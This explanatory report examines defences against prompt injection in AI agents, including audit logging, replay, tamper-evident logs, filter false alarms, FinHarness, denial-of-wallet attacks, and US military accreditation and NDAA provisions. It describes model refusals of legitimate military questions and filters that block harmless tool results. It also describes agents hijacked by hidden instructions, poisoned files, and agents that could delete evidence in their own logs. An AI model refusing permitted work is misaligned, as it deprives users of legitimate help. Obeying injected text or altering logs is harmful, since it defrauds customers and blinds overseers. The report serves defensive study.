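"Replay" can mean running the model again on the same input, or stepping through a past run using the responses recorded at the time. Running a hosted model again is a new experiment, as *NovaFabric* (2026) notes. The paper describes software for recording agents and does not promise to reproduce a hosted model's exact output.

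Replaying stored responses avoids the problem. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) gives each request to the model a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. When the program makes the same request during a replay, the system finds the matching hash and returns the stored response without calling the model.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for such a replay to be reliable. The starting point, code and settings must be the same, and the ordinary software must behave the same way given the same inputs. The record must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay must also check that each request matches the original before returning the stored response.

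With a record that complete, an investigator doesn't need replay to establish what happened. In the Harland case, an investigator could read the invoice as the model received it, the tool call the model wrote and the payment system's reply. Replay is more useful to engineers who want to know whether repaired software would have stopped the payment. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that returns some stored responses and runs the rest of the program live with the new code. On six recorded failures, its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Recording added 23 millionths of a second per event, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. However, the test used simulated models and did not measure the cost of storing and protecting the records.

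### Finding the text that caused an action

Even with a good log, an investigator may have to search thousands of entries. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts from a suspicious action, such as a deleted file, and works backwards. It links each tool call to the information that led to it, marks the calls that fall outside the user's request, and follows the marked calls back to the outside text where they began.

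Yao and colleagues tested the method on 600 successful injections hidden among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94% of cases, it found the exact log line where the hostile text entered. In a smaller comparison of 100 attacks, it scored 94%, against 76% for the best earlier method and 70% for a general coding agent that read the logs directly. The method assumes that nobody has altered the logs, and it covers only attacks that lead to a tool call, so it would not explain why a staff officer's summary left out a report.

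Insufficient logging can also hide the source of an incident. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe an analyst investigating a research assistant that had produced a false report about a share price. The log was detailed enough to trace the problem to the organisation's own document store, but not to the poisoned file, so the analyst still had 1,518 places in the code to consider as the point of entry. The paper's tool, Origin, narrowed the candidates to the one correct place in each of eight test incidents. It works on applications whose code fixes the order of steps, and does not yet cover agents in which the model chooses what to do next. If the assistant had logged the name of each file it opened, the analyst could have gone straight to the list of files.

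An investigator who finds where hostile text entered must still show that it caused the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes testing this by returning the agent to an earlier step, changing one thing and running it forward many times. Suppose a support agent issued a refund after reading a message with a hidden instruction. If it issues the refund in 40 of 100 runs with the instruction and in none without it, the instruction very probably caused the refund.

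Such tests need simulated tools, so that no real money moves, and enough runs to detect an effect. Yun and colleagues had one suitable incident in their banking data and re-ran it twice with the suspect text and twice without. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so they learned nothing about its cause. Results are also less reliable if a hosted model has changed since the incident.

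### Why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that organisations increasingly use this text as an audit log, and warns that such audits are unsound if the text does not reflect the model's actual computation.

A model's reasoning is text the model generated, and it can leave out what influenced the output. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history in which the US president Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and its reasoning gave no sign that it was overriding the request. Similarly, a hijacked payments agent could write that an invoice was overdue and never mention the hidden instruction. Hostile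 text in the context window can also influence the reasoning.

Investigators may not have the full text of a model's reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert note a trend during 2025 towards encrypting it and showing users only a summary. The remaining text can still provide leads, and AgentTracer's results depend on it, but an investigator should confirm each lead against the stored inputs and tool calls.

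### Protecting the log without losing the evidence

A log detailed enough to explain an injection is also a valuable target, because it brings together customers' account details, internal documents and sometimes passwords or keys that passed through a tool. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its conversation transcripts and login credentials under the same folder. A log of the staff officer's assistant would be as secret as the reports, so a technician without the right clearance could not investigate a fault.

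Removing sensitive details from an audit log can destroy evidence. If a bank blanks out every account number, a reviewer can no longer see that the account on an invoice was the one the agent paid. The bank could instead replace each number with the same code throughout the log and store the key to the codes on another system. But the reviewer needs the exact words of any injected text, so the bank has to keep an encrypted original and restrict who can open it. If staff use a language model to review the log, they must treat the stored text as untrusted, since it could redirect that model too.

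An agent that can write to its own log can also alter or delete evidence of what it did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against the system logs. In OpenClaw, tool calls that appear in the running log but not in the transcript may indicate tampering.

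Khatchadourian tested whether checks would detect missing tool calls by deleting either the first call or all of them from the records of 48 runs. The altered records of repeated runs still fully agreed with one another, and a format check accepted every one. A check for required tools caught half of the deletions. Comparing each record with a second one, made as each tool finished, caught them all. But the same program produced both records, so one fault or intruder could have affected both. A bank should keep the second record on a different system, such as the payment system's own log.

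Evidence can also disappear without an attacker. In Khatchadourian's earlier study, the test software rewrote the logs of the cases a reviewer would most want to examine, those in which the decision changed between runs, and left the tools' outputs blank.

Hashes can reveal later changes. The software computes a hash for each log entry from the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

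In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all of these hashes, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators cannot alter. This protects entries once the software has written them, but cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded.

### How long to keep the records

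US brokerage firms have some of the most detailed record-keeping duties. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they must keep communications about their business for at least three years, and ledgers and similar accounts for at least six. FINRA's Rule 4511 sets a default of six years for records that FINRA requires without specifying a period. Since 2022, the SEC has let firms store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion, so that the firm can recreate the original. Banks have separate duties. For example, US anti-money-laundering rules require them to keep details of most transfers of $3,000 or more for five years.

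A 2021 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-21-31, requires federal agencies to keep most security logs in searchable storage for 12 months and in an archive for a further 18 months. National security systems, including many military ones, follow separate rules. Thirty months would usually be long enough to investigate a poisoned file that an assistant retrieved months after someone added it. But the memorandum concerns conventional sources such as logins and network traffic, so an agency could comply without keeping a copy of the assistant's context window.

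These rules predate agents, and it is unsettled how far they cover prompts and outputs. An email that an agent sends to a brokerage customer is a business communication like any other. It is less clear whether the rules cover a question an employee types into an internal assistant, the documents that software adds to the question, or a draft that nobody sends. A firm could compare these to search queries or rough notes, but a regulator could answer that they are business records if the output led to a trade or to advice for a customer.

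Federal record schedules generally let agencies destroy intermediate material once they have finished the final document and no longer need the earlier versions. If a headquarters treated prompts and retrieved text this way, it could lawfully keep a summary and delete the only evidence that hostile text had shaped it. A safer policy is to keep the full context of any payment, disclosure or official assessment for as long as the record of the action, and to set a shorter period for routine queries.

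## What security controls cost in accuracy, speed and availability

Most security controls interfere with a system's work, though detailed records rarely do more than take up storage. Controls can make a system refuse a legitimate task or do it worse. CaMeL, for example, completed only about half of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Controls also add delay and expense, because every check takes time and many need another call to a model. They can stop work altogether if they fail or if an attacker deliberately triggers them.

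### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a bank's systems read a million messages a day, of which ten are attacks. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless messages. On an average day:

$$\text{real alarms} = 10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 999{,}990 \times 0.005 \approx 5{,}000$$

Only about one alarm in 500 is real, even though the filter judges 99.5% of messages correctly. Harmless messages outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones. The table shows how the share of real alarms changes if the bank improves the filter or moves it.

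| Arrangement | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.19% |
| Filter catches every attack | 10 | 5,000 | 0.20% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Original filter, run only on messages that lead to an action | 7.6 | 10 | 43% |

At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing the original filter's output would take about 42 hours a day, which is full-time work for five or six people. The reviewers would also become less accurate, both because approval turns into a habit and because real attacks are rare among the alarms. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated luggage scans for tools missed 7% of them when half the scans contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the bank's reviewers missed 30% of the real alarms, the filter and reviewers together would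 catch about 67% of attacks instead of 95%. Blocking every flagged message would remove the need for reviewers, but it would also block 5,000 legitimate messages a day.

Moving the filter helps more than improving it. In the last row, the bank runs it only when a message has led an agent to propose a payment or send data out. An assumed 2,000 messages a day do this, including eight of the ten attacks. The filter then raises about 18 alarms a day, few enough for a reviewer to spend several minutes on each. However, the bank no longer checks for the other two attacks, which might put a false warning in a customer's app without any tool call.

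When a filter scans everything an agent reads, one false alarm can stop a whole task. If an agent reads 20 tool results during a task and the filter has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, nearly 10% of legitimate tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

### Filters that block harmless text

Many real filters have false-alarm rates well above 0.5%. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) studied what they call over-defence, in which a filter flags a harmless sentence because it contains words common in attacks. One filter flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a code warning, apparently because of the word "ignore". Li and Liu's test set, NotInject, has 339 harmless texts, each containing one to three such words. Each of the four open-source filters they tested judged fewer than 60% of the texts correctly; random guessing would score 50%.

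Li, Liu and colleagues (*PIGuard*, 2025) trained a filter and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so each one the filter flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens and retrained the filter with the texts included. The resulting filter, PIGuard, was first called InjecGuard. Its accuracy averaged more than 83% across ordinary text, attacks and NotInject. Several later models do much better on NotInject. In a comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), false-alarm rates on texts with three trigger words ranged from zero to 10.6%.

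PIGuard did badly, however, on the kind of records that agents read. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026), who did not help develop PIGuard, ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attack present, so every result was harmless. The table shows five of the 15 filters tested. The first two columns use each filter's default threshold, and the last shows how many injections the filter caught after Liu adjusted its threshold to give 1% false alarms.

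| Filter | Harmless tool results flagged | Honest tasks stopped | Injections caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard flagged the message confirming the new password, so a system that stopped whenever the filter flagged a message would have left the bill unpaid. A filter that raises few false alarms on ordinary prose can raise many on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. The newer filters in the table show that a low false-alarm rate is possible, but Liu tested them only against fixed attacks.

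A filter that does well in one setting can do badly in another. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested filters on long synthetic documents, and PromptGuard 2 flagged 95% of the harmless inputs in an email-summary task. Length may be part of the reason, because this filter scans a document in segments and each one can trigger a false alarm. With a 1% chance per segment, a harmless document of 100 segments would trigger an alarm 63% of the time. Buyers should therefore test a filter on documents as long as those it will screen.

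Prompt injection filters can wrongly block harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a filter could score above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and still block about a third of harmless security-related texts from public sources. None of the filters they trained could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher with false alarms below 10% on these texts, whatever threshold was used. Training on more harmless examples nearly solved the problem for texts written for the benchmark, but not for the public ones. They chose the texts to provoke errors, so the rates do not apply to everyday traffic, although a bank's fraud team or a military cyber unit reads such material every day.

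The main model can also refuse legitimate work. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The 31 public models tested refused outright between 25.8% and 98.2% of the questions. These refusals come from general safety training rather than a defence against injection. The researchers' company sells military models, and the refusal rates are higher than an officer would meet in routine work. But an organisation that measures only its filter's false alarms would miss refusals by the main model.

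*Clouding the Mirror* (2026) examined models that identify phishing websites and found that stronger injection defences barely reduced their accuracy on legitimate sites, provided the model was capable enough. The defences added a modest amount of computation compared with running the model itself.

### FinHarness and the cost of checking every step

FinHarness, which Jia and colleagues tested on FinVault's financial tasks, varies how closely it checks each step to try to catch attacks without stopping honest work. Ordinary software scores the user's request for warning signs, such as a large amount or pressure to act quickly. Before each tool call, it also scores the proposed action and takes the higher score as that step's risk.

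A cheap language model then usually judges whether the call should go ahead, but a stronger one takes over when the scores of the last five steps total more than 1.0. In one example, a customer sought approval for a 20-million-yuan invoice for vague consulting services. Each of the five steps scored only 0.22, so a judge that looked at each step alone let the attack succeed. Adding the scores gave 1.1, which brought in the stronger judge at the last step.

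FinHarness blocks a call only if the judge rates it unsafe. If the rating is uncertain, FinHarness shows the agent the warning signs and lets it refuse, change its plan, ask a person or continue. The table compares FinHarness with two rival controls, which Jia and colleagues had to adapt to the benchmark.

| Control | Legitimate cases approved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added control | 41.1% | 38.3% |
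| FinHarness | 39.3% | 15.0% |
| FinHarness, strong judge at every step | 37.4% | 8.4% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| InferAct, adapted | 8.4% | 0.9% |

The competing controls stopped more attacks than FinHarness but approved only nine of the 107 legitimate cases. FinHarness approved 42 and the agent with no added control approved 44, a difference too small to mean much in a single run. FinHarness called the strong judge 138 times, compared with 646 when that judge handled every step. The researchers did not record the full computing bill, so the saving is unknown.

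FinHarness added more model calls to legitimate cases (about four each) than to attacks (about two and a half), partly because it cut many attacks short. The strong judge handled about a fifth of the checks in each group, so the scores seem to reflect how risky an action is rather than whether anyone is attacking. A bank would therefore add the most delay to its largest and most complicated legitimate transactions.

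FinHarness improved on simpler controls against only some kinds of attack. In a larger test, forged documents and emotional pressure succeeded far less often against FinHarness than against a cheap judge alone. But among the 24 attacks labelled direct injection, the success rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Although this sample is small, a bank worried mainly about injection should not rely on the overall average.

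### Attacks on availability and budgets

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can also trigger a safeguard's false alarms on purpose to block honest users. If a bank's assistant refuses to answer whenever one transaction record looks suspicious, anyone who can send a customer a payment may be able to stop the assistant from answering that customer. Withholding only the suspicious record would limit the damage.

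Attackers can also slow down controls that use a language model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text could make such a check take up to 148 times as long, and that a strict limit on the check either let attacks through or blocked honest users.

A denial-of-wallet attack tries to run up the victim's bill. An agent resends its context window at every step, so material it reads early adds to the cost of every later step. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who control the results of an outside service the agent is already allowed to use. These results look relevant to the task but keep the agent working at the victim's expense. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, while the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025. A headquarters that runs a model on its own hardware would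 lose computing capacity instead of money, and other users might have to wait.

A list of approved tools does not prevent this attack, because the service is already on the list. Zhang and colleagues instead set limits on the size and growth of the history, the number of tool calls and total spending. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays.

The same limits can interrupt legitimate work. A cap on consecutive tool calls cut off all 60 test runs of legitimate tasks with eight to twelve steps. A replacement rule that also considered how fast the history was growing interrupted none of them. In another test, a fixed budget of $0.10 let an agent finish 13 of 24 long tasks. Nine of the others ran out of money after completing nine of their ten stages. When the budget could rise to $0.16 as ordinary software confirmed progress, the agent finished 22. The second budget also allowed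 more total spending, so the test does not show that releasing money in stages helped. A company should measure what its longest legitimate tasks cost before it sets a limit.

### Stopping or continuing with less

A control fails closed if work stops when the check is uncertain or unavailable, and fails open if work continues. Jia and colleagues compared the two settings using LlamaFirewall, whose warnings normally go to a person. When they treated the warnings as advice, the agent approved 50.5% of legitimate cases, and 40.2% of attacks succeeded. When they counted every warning as a block, approvals of legitimate cases fell to 26.2% and successful attacks to 5.6%. They calculated the second pair of figures from the same logs, so detection was the same and only the response to warnings differed.

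The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person when uncertain. They also recommend graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. They do not explain how to choose between the two, which depends on how much harm a delay would cause.

Holding a suspicious payment usually costs little. Suppose a filter flags a payment of €9,400 and one such alarm in 500 is real. Letting these payments through would lose the company about €19 per alarm on average, so holding the payment makes sense if the delay and review cost less than that. They probably do for an invoice due next week, but delaying a payment that must settle today could bring a larger penalty. The company can then keep part of the service running by letting the agent pay established accounts while staff handle new or changed ones by telephone.

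Suppose a military headquarters has ten minutes to warn a convoy about a threat on its route, and a filter flags one of the reports its assistant is summarising. If the assistant waits for a security specialist, the convoy may get no warning. If it drops the flagged report without telling anyone, an officer reading the summary may miss the only report that mentions the threat. A better fallback is to summarise the other reports and show the flagged one in its original wording, with a note that the filter flagged it. If the assistant fails completely, ordinary software can still list the reports by time and place.

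A fallback should remove the agent's powers but keep its checks. If the same assistant could also send orders to the convoy, the system should withdraw that power when the check fails, and the officer should send the warning by radio. This works only if staff still know the manual procedure, so the headquarters needs to practise without the assistant.

Overload can create a security problem. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a planning fault makes several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce invented results, others accept them, and one eventually selects a malicious tool. Limits that interrupt long-running tasks would help whether the fault was accidental or caused by an attacker.

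### Where security and reliability agree

Some measures, most clearly narrowing the task, make a system both safer and more dependable. An assistant that only extracts the amount, supplier and due date from an invoice gives hostile text less to exploit than one told to "deal with" the invoice. Staff can also test it more thoroughly because they know what a correct answer looks like, but someone else must handle unusual invoices. The six agencies recommend clear, limited objectives with explicit rules on what the agent must not do.

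Removing unneeded context also helps with both security and accuracy. Withholding payment descriptions, for instance, removes one route for prompt injection and leaves the model less to misread. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full history of tool results raised costs by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or condensing older ones. But when older results were deleted, agents completed only two of 12 tasks that depended on them. When ordinary software condensed those results into short factual notes, agents completed ten or 11 of the 12, depending on the model provider. An organisation should therefore decide which facts later steps need before it removes anything.

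Filters can also raise fewer false alarms when their input is cleaner or labelled more specifically. Liu found that removing the field labels from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about as many injections. Another filter, Sheltron, accepts a tag that identifies the type of text. In a customer service test, tagging the text as a tool result instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

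Cited sources help users catch both attacks and honest mistakes. The six agencies want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from. If every statement in an intelligence summary links to a report, the officer can check a surprising claim quickly, and software can list any reports the summary never cites. Because a model can invent a citation, software should also confirm that each cited report exists and contains any figure attributed to it. False information in a real source would still pass this test, as the false total on the Harland invoice would.

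## Military accreditation and security law

A US military office cannot put a language model on a defence network until an official has formally accepted the security risk. The approval process is much older than language models and deals mainly with the computers, accounts and connections around the model. Since December 2025, a federal law has also required the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to write a policy that covers prompt injection.

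### GenAI.mil and its agents

GenAI.mil, the Department of War's main portal for AI tools, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). It serves about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted the contract to bar its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on access for any lawful purpose.

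Officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use the portal. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, Graham reported that another senior official had put the number at more than 2 million in one week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The total number of users cannot be lower than the number in a single week, so at least one figure is wrong or out of date. Mazol's is probably the older one, since Michael Aaron Cody had already quoted 1.7 million on 7 September (2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*).

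In March 2026, GenAI.mil gained Agent Designer, which lets staff build an agent by describing its job in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can perform multi-step tasks, take in various data sources and be ready for a whole team to use at once. Suggested uses include writing after-action reports and analysing financial data. *Gemini for Government*, a post by a Google vice president (Kelly, 2026), adds meeting notes and project checklists. Neither description mentions sending messages or changing records in other systems, so many of these agents may resemble the staff officer's summarising assistant more than an agent that makes payments. Sharing agents adds a risk, because a colleague who runs someone else's agent may not know that outsiders can write to one of its sources.

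Staff had built 100,000 agents by 23 April, according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). A later Google-sponsored page, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, gives a total of more than half a million. Both figures count agents created, many of which may be abandoned experiments.

Outside text can enter GenAI.mil through uploaded files, through the sources an agent reads and through the web. At the launch, the department presented Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to make answers more reliable. It probably does reduce invented answers, but it also puts text by strangers into the context window. Khodayari's team found an injection on roughly one web page in 124,000. Suppose that half a million frequent users each cause the model to read five web pages a day, and that these pages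 are typical of the ones the team searched:

$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 5}{124{,}000} \approx 20 \text{ pages with injections a day}$$

Few of these injections would be attempts at theft, and models seldom obeyed the ones in that study, so on average they seem to be a minor nuisance. That average is little help in judging the threat from a page that a foreign intelligence service writes for a particular military staff to find.

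### What an authority to operate covers

The department sorts cloud services by the most sensitive data they may hold. Impact Level 2 covers public information, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 adds more sensitive information of that kind and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers secret data. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that law or policy requires the government to protect, such as some contract and personnel records. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all have Level 5 approval on GenAI.mil.

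An authority to operate is the formal decision by a US government official to accept a system's security risk and let it run. The system's owners judge how much harm a breach would do, then select controls from a standard catalogue and put them in place. Assessors check the controls. The official then reviews the remaining risk and either refuses the system or approves it, perhaps with conditions. Monitoring continues after approval.

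The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (July 2025) describes an assistant that answered questions using documents its users uploaded. The assistant's authority to operate at Impact Level 5 did not allow users to enter classified data, export-controlled data or personal information.

The table compares the FAQ's main protections with the risk that remains if a user uploads a document containing hostile text.

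| Protection | What it establishes | Remaining risk from hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | NIPRGPT has no access to networks or applications outside the approved boundary | A false or incomplete answer inside the boundary |
| Access control | Users log in with multifactor authentication, and their documents stay private unless they share them | The model reads the text with the access of the user who uploaded it |
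| Encryption | Someone who copies the stored data cannot read it | The model receives the document in readable form |
| Monitoring | The system logs all interactions, and a defence security team responds to incidents | The log shows an authorised user asking an ordinary question |

These protections control who may use the system and where data may go. Without them, an adversary might read the documents directly, without needing an injection. But a contractor's report can come from a genuine account, pass a virus scan and be suitable for Level 5, and still contain an instruction to the model. The FAQ does not mention prompt injection or specify whether the logs keep the passages that the system retrieves.

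The FAQ makes users responsible for checking whether answers are true. An officer can check a surprising statement against its source, but would have to know what the original reports contained to notice that a summary has left one out.

In its launch announcement, the department said that Impact Level 5 certification made the tools on GenAI.mil "secure for operational use". That reasonably describes the hosting, but the certification does not show how often the models follow instructions in hostile text. The three products share an Impact Level, yet in published tests injection success rates have differed widely between developers' models. An official deciding whether to approve an agent needs test results for the exact model and tools as well as the certificate.

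Accreditation could cover more of the risk from prompt injection. In August 2025, NIST proposed supplements to its catalogue of security controls to cover AI systems, including some for agents. An authorising official can already attach conditions, for example by approving an assistant for uploaded files but not for web search, or by requiring a test with hostile documents before each change of model.

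### How isolation limits theft

The system boundary does more than any other part of accreditation to prevent exfiltration. An attack like EchoLeak cannot deliver data to the attacker if the network blocks requests to outside servers. OpenAI promises to keep data on GenAI.mil within the government environment and not to use it to train its public or commercial models.

Any permitted connection weakens this protection. A web search sends a query out of the system, so an assessor should ask what a query may contain and who can read it. Data can also reach the wrong people without crossing the boundary. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil supports files, projects and custom assistants. A shared assistant could expose one unit's contract records to another unit that has no need to see them. The Impact Level alone would not prevent this, because both units might be entitled to use Level 5 systems.

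Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict information to named people. These systems are more isolated, but a false summary has more serious consequences there, and the documents on those networks include material the armed forces collected from adversaries.

Users of GenAI.mil can partly check for prompt injection by comparing answers from different models. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, they can now get a second and third opinion. If three models summarise the same reports and only one leaves a report out, an officer has a reason to examine that report. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that the summaries are reliable, since the same hostile text may mislead all three.

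### Red-team results and allied practice

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The Air Force's FAQ says that a certified military red team tested NIPRGPT's infrastructure and models extensively, but it gives no results. It also classes the details of the system's architecture and security as controlled information. Publishing the attacks' success rate, with the number of attempts and the kind of attacker, would let other offices judge the risk and would reveal much less to adversaries than publishing a working attack.

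In January 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published figures from a test in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried out three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. This total is hard to use as a security measure because it combines different kinds of fault and doesn't include an attack success rate. But its publication shows that a defence department can release some information about such tests without disclosing the attacks.

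The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1507 stops the department from abolishing certain red teams unless it first provides a certification to Congress. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who decide whether to grant cloud services an authority to operate. Faster decisions could shorten delays that add no security, but a red team needs time to adapt its attacks to a particular system.

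In 2023, the UK Ministry of Defence began to replace accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design, under which the people running a programme stay responsible for its cyber security throughout its life. This suits language models because a supplier can change the model, or a user can connect a new data source, long after approval. In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a similar move towards automation and continuous monitoring. Both changes help against prompt injection only if someone keeps testing for it.

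Australia has gone further in naming the threat. In 2024 it added a control to its Information Security Manual, the government's main catalogue of security controls, directing developers of language model applications to address the risks on OWASP's list, where prompt injection ranks first. The control sets no required success rate, so assessors still have to decide how much protection is enough. NATO's revised AI strategy, also from 2024, called for alliance-wide arrangements for testing and evaluating AI, which could eventually spare members from repeating the same tests.

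### Three provisions of the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, nine days after GenAI.mil opened.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must cover "adversarial prompt injection", which the section lists separately from jailbreaks, as well as data leakage, model tampering and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and require staff to learn to recognise weaknesses specific to AI. Congress did not prescribe specific controls or a maximum attack success rate, so the department could comply with a policy that relies on filters or one that limits what agents can do.

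Section 1512 also required a review of how well existing practices work, with a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess the risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software, and consider commercial products that protect AI systems while they run.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department of Defense. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, theft and incident reporting, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The department must then change its purchasing rules so that contractors follow the framework. It must also weigh the security benefits against slower AI development.

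Unlike section 1512, section 1513 does not name prompt injection. Its list could cover injection under "adversarial tampering", but that phrase more naturally describes altering the model or its training data. A contractor could protect its model from theft and alteration and still supply an assistant that follows instructions in hostile emails, so the framework would need to include injection explicitly.

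*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a team, led by the Defense Department's chief AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must include testing procedures and security requirements, and the department must use it to assess every "major" AI system. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or the department's other work, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.

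GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold, but most of the agents built on it probably do not. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) criticises the threshold because some of the most powerful systems may have few users. An agent that helps 20 analysts prepare intelligence assessments could matter more than one that helps thousands of people fill in travel forms, yet section 1533 would not clearly require a separate assessment of the analysts' agent.

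| Deadline | Requirement | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Have an AI security policy that covers prompt injection | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on AI security practices and gaps | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that lead on each kind of AI application | 1533 |
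| 1 June 2027 | Finish the standard assessment method | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |
| None | Complete the contractor framework | 1513 |

The last assessments are due more than two years after GenAI.mil opened. Basumallik and colleagues note that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the department will have replaced many of its current models by then. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its purchasing procedures so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the assessment method is due.

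### Progress by December 2026

Four of the deadlines had passed by December 2026, but that does not show that the department met them. The report and the update go to congressional committees, and the act does not require the department to publish them or the policy. Contractors and allied armed forces may therefore be unable to find out what the policy requires on prompt injection. Basumallik and colleagues had the same problem with another provision of the act, on a committee to plan for advanced AI. At the end of June, no public document showed whether the department had set up the committee.

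Section 1513 directs the department to build the contractor framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect defence information. On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that programme, due to begin on 10 November, to look for ways to reduce the burden on companies, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the certification took years to move from law into practice. Section 1513 sets no completion date, so the new framework could face a similar delay.

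Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported on the department's training plans in November. The training could help meet section 1512's requirement if it teaches staff how AI systems fail as well as how to use them.

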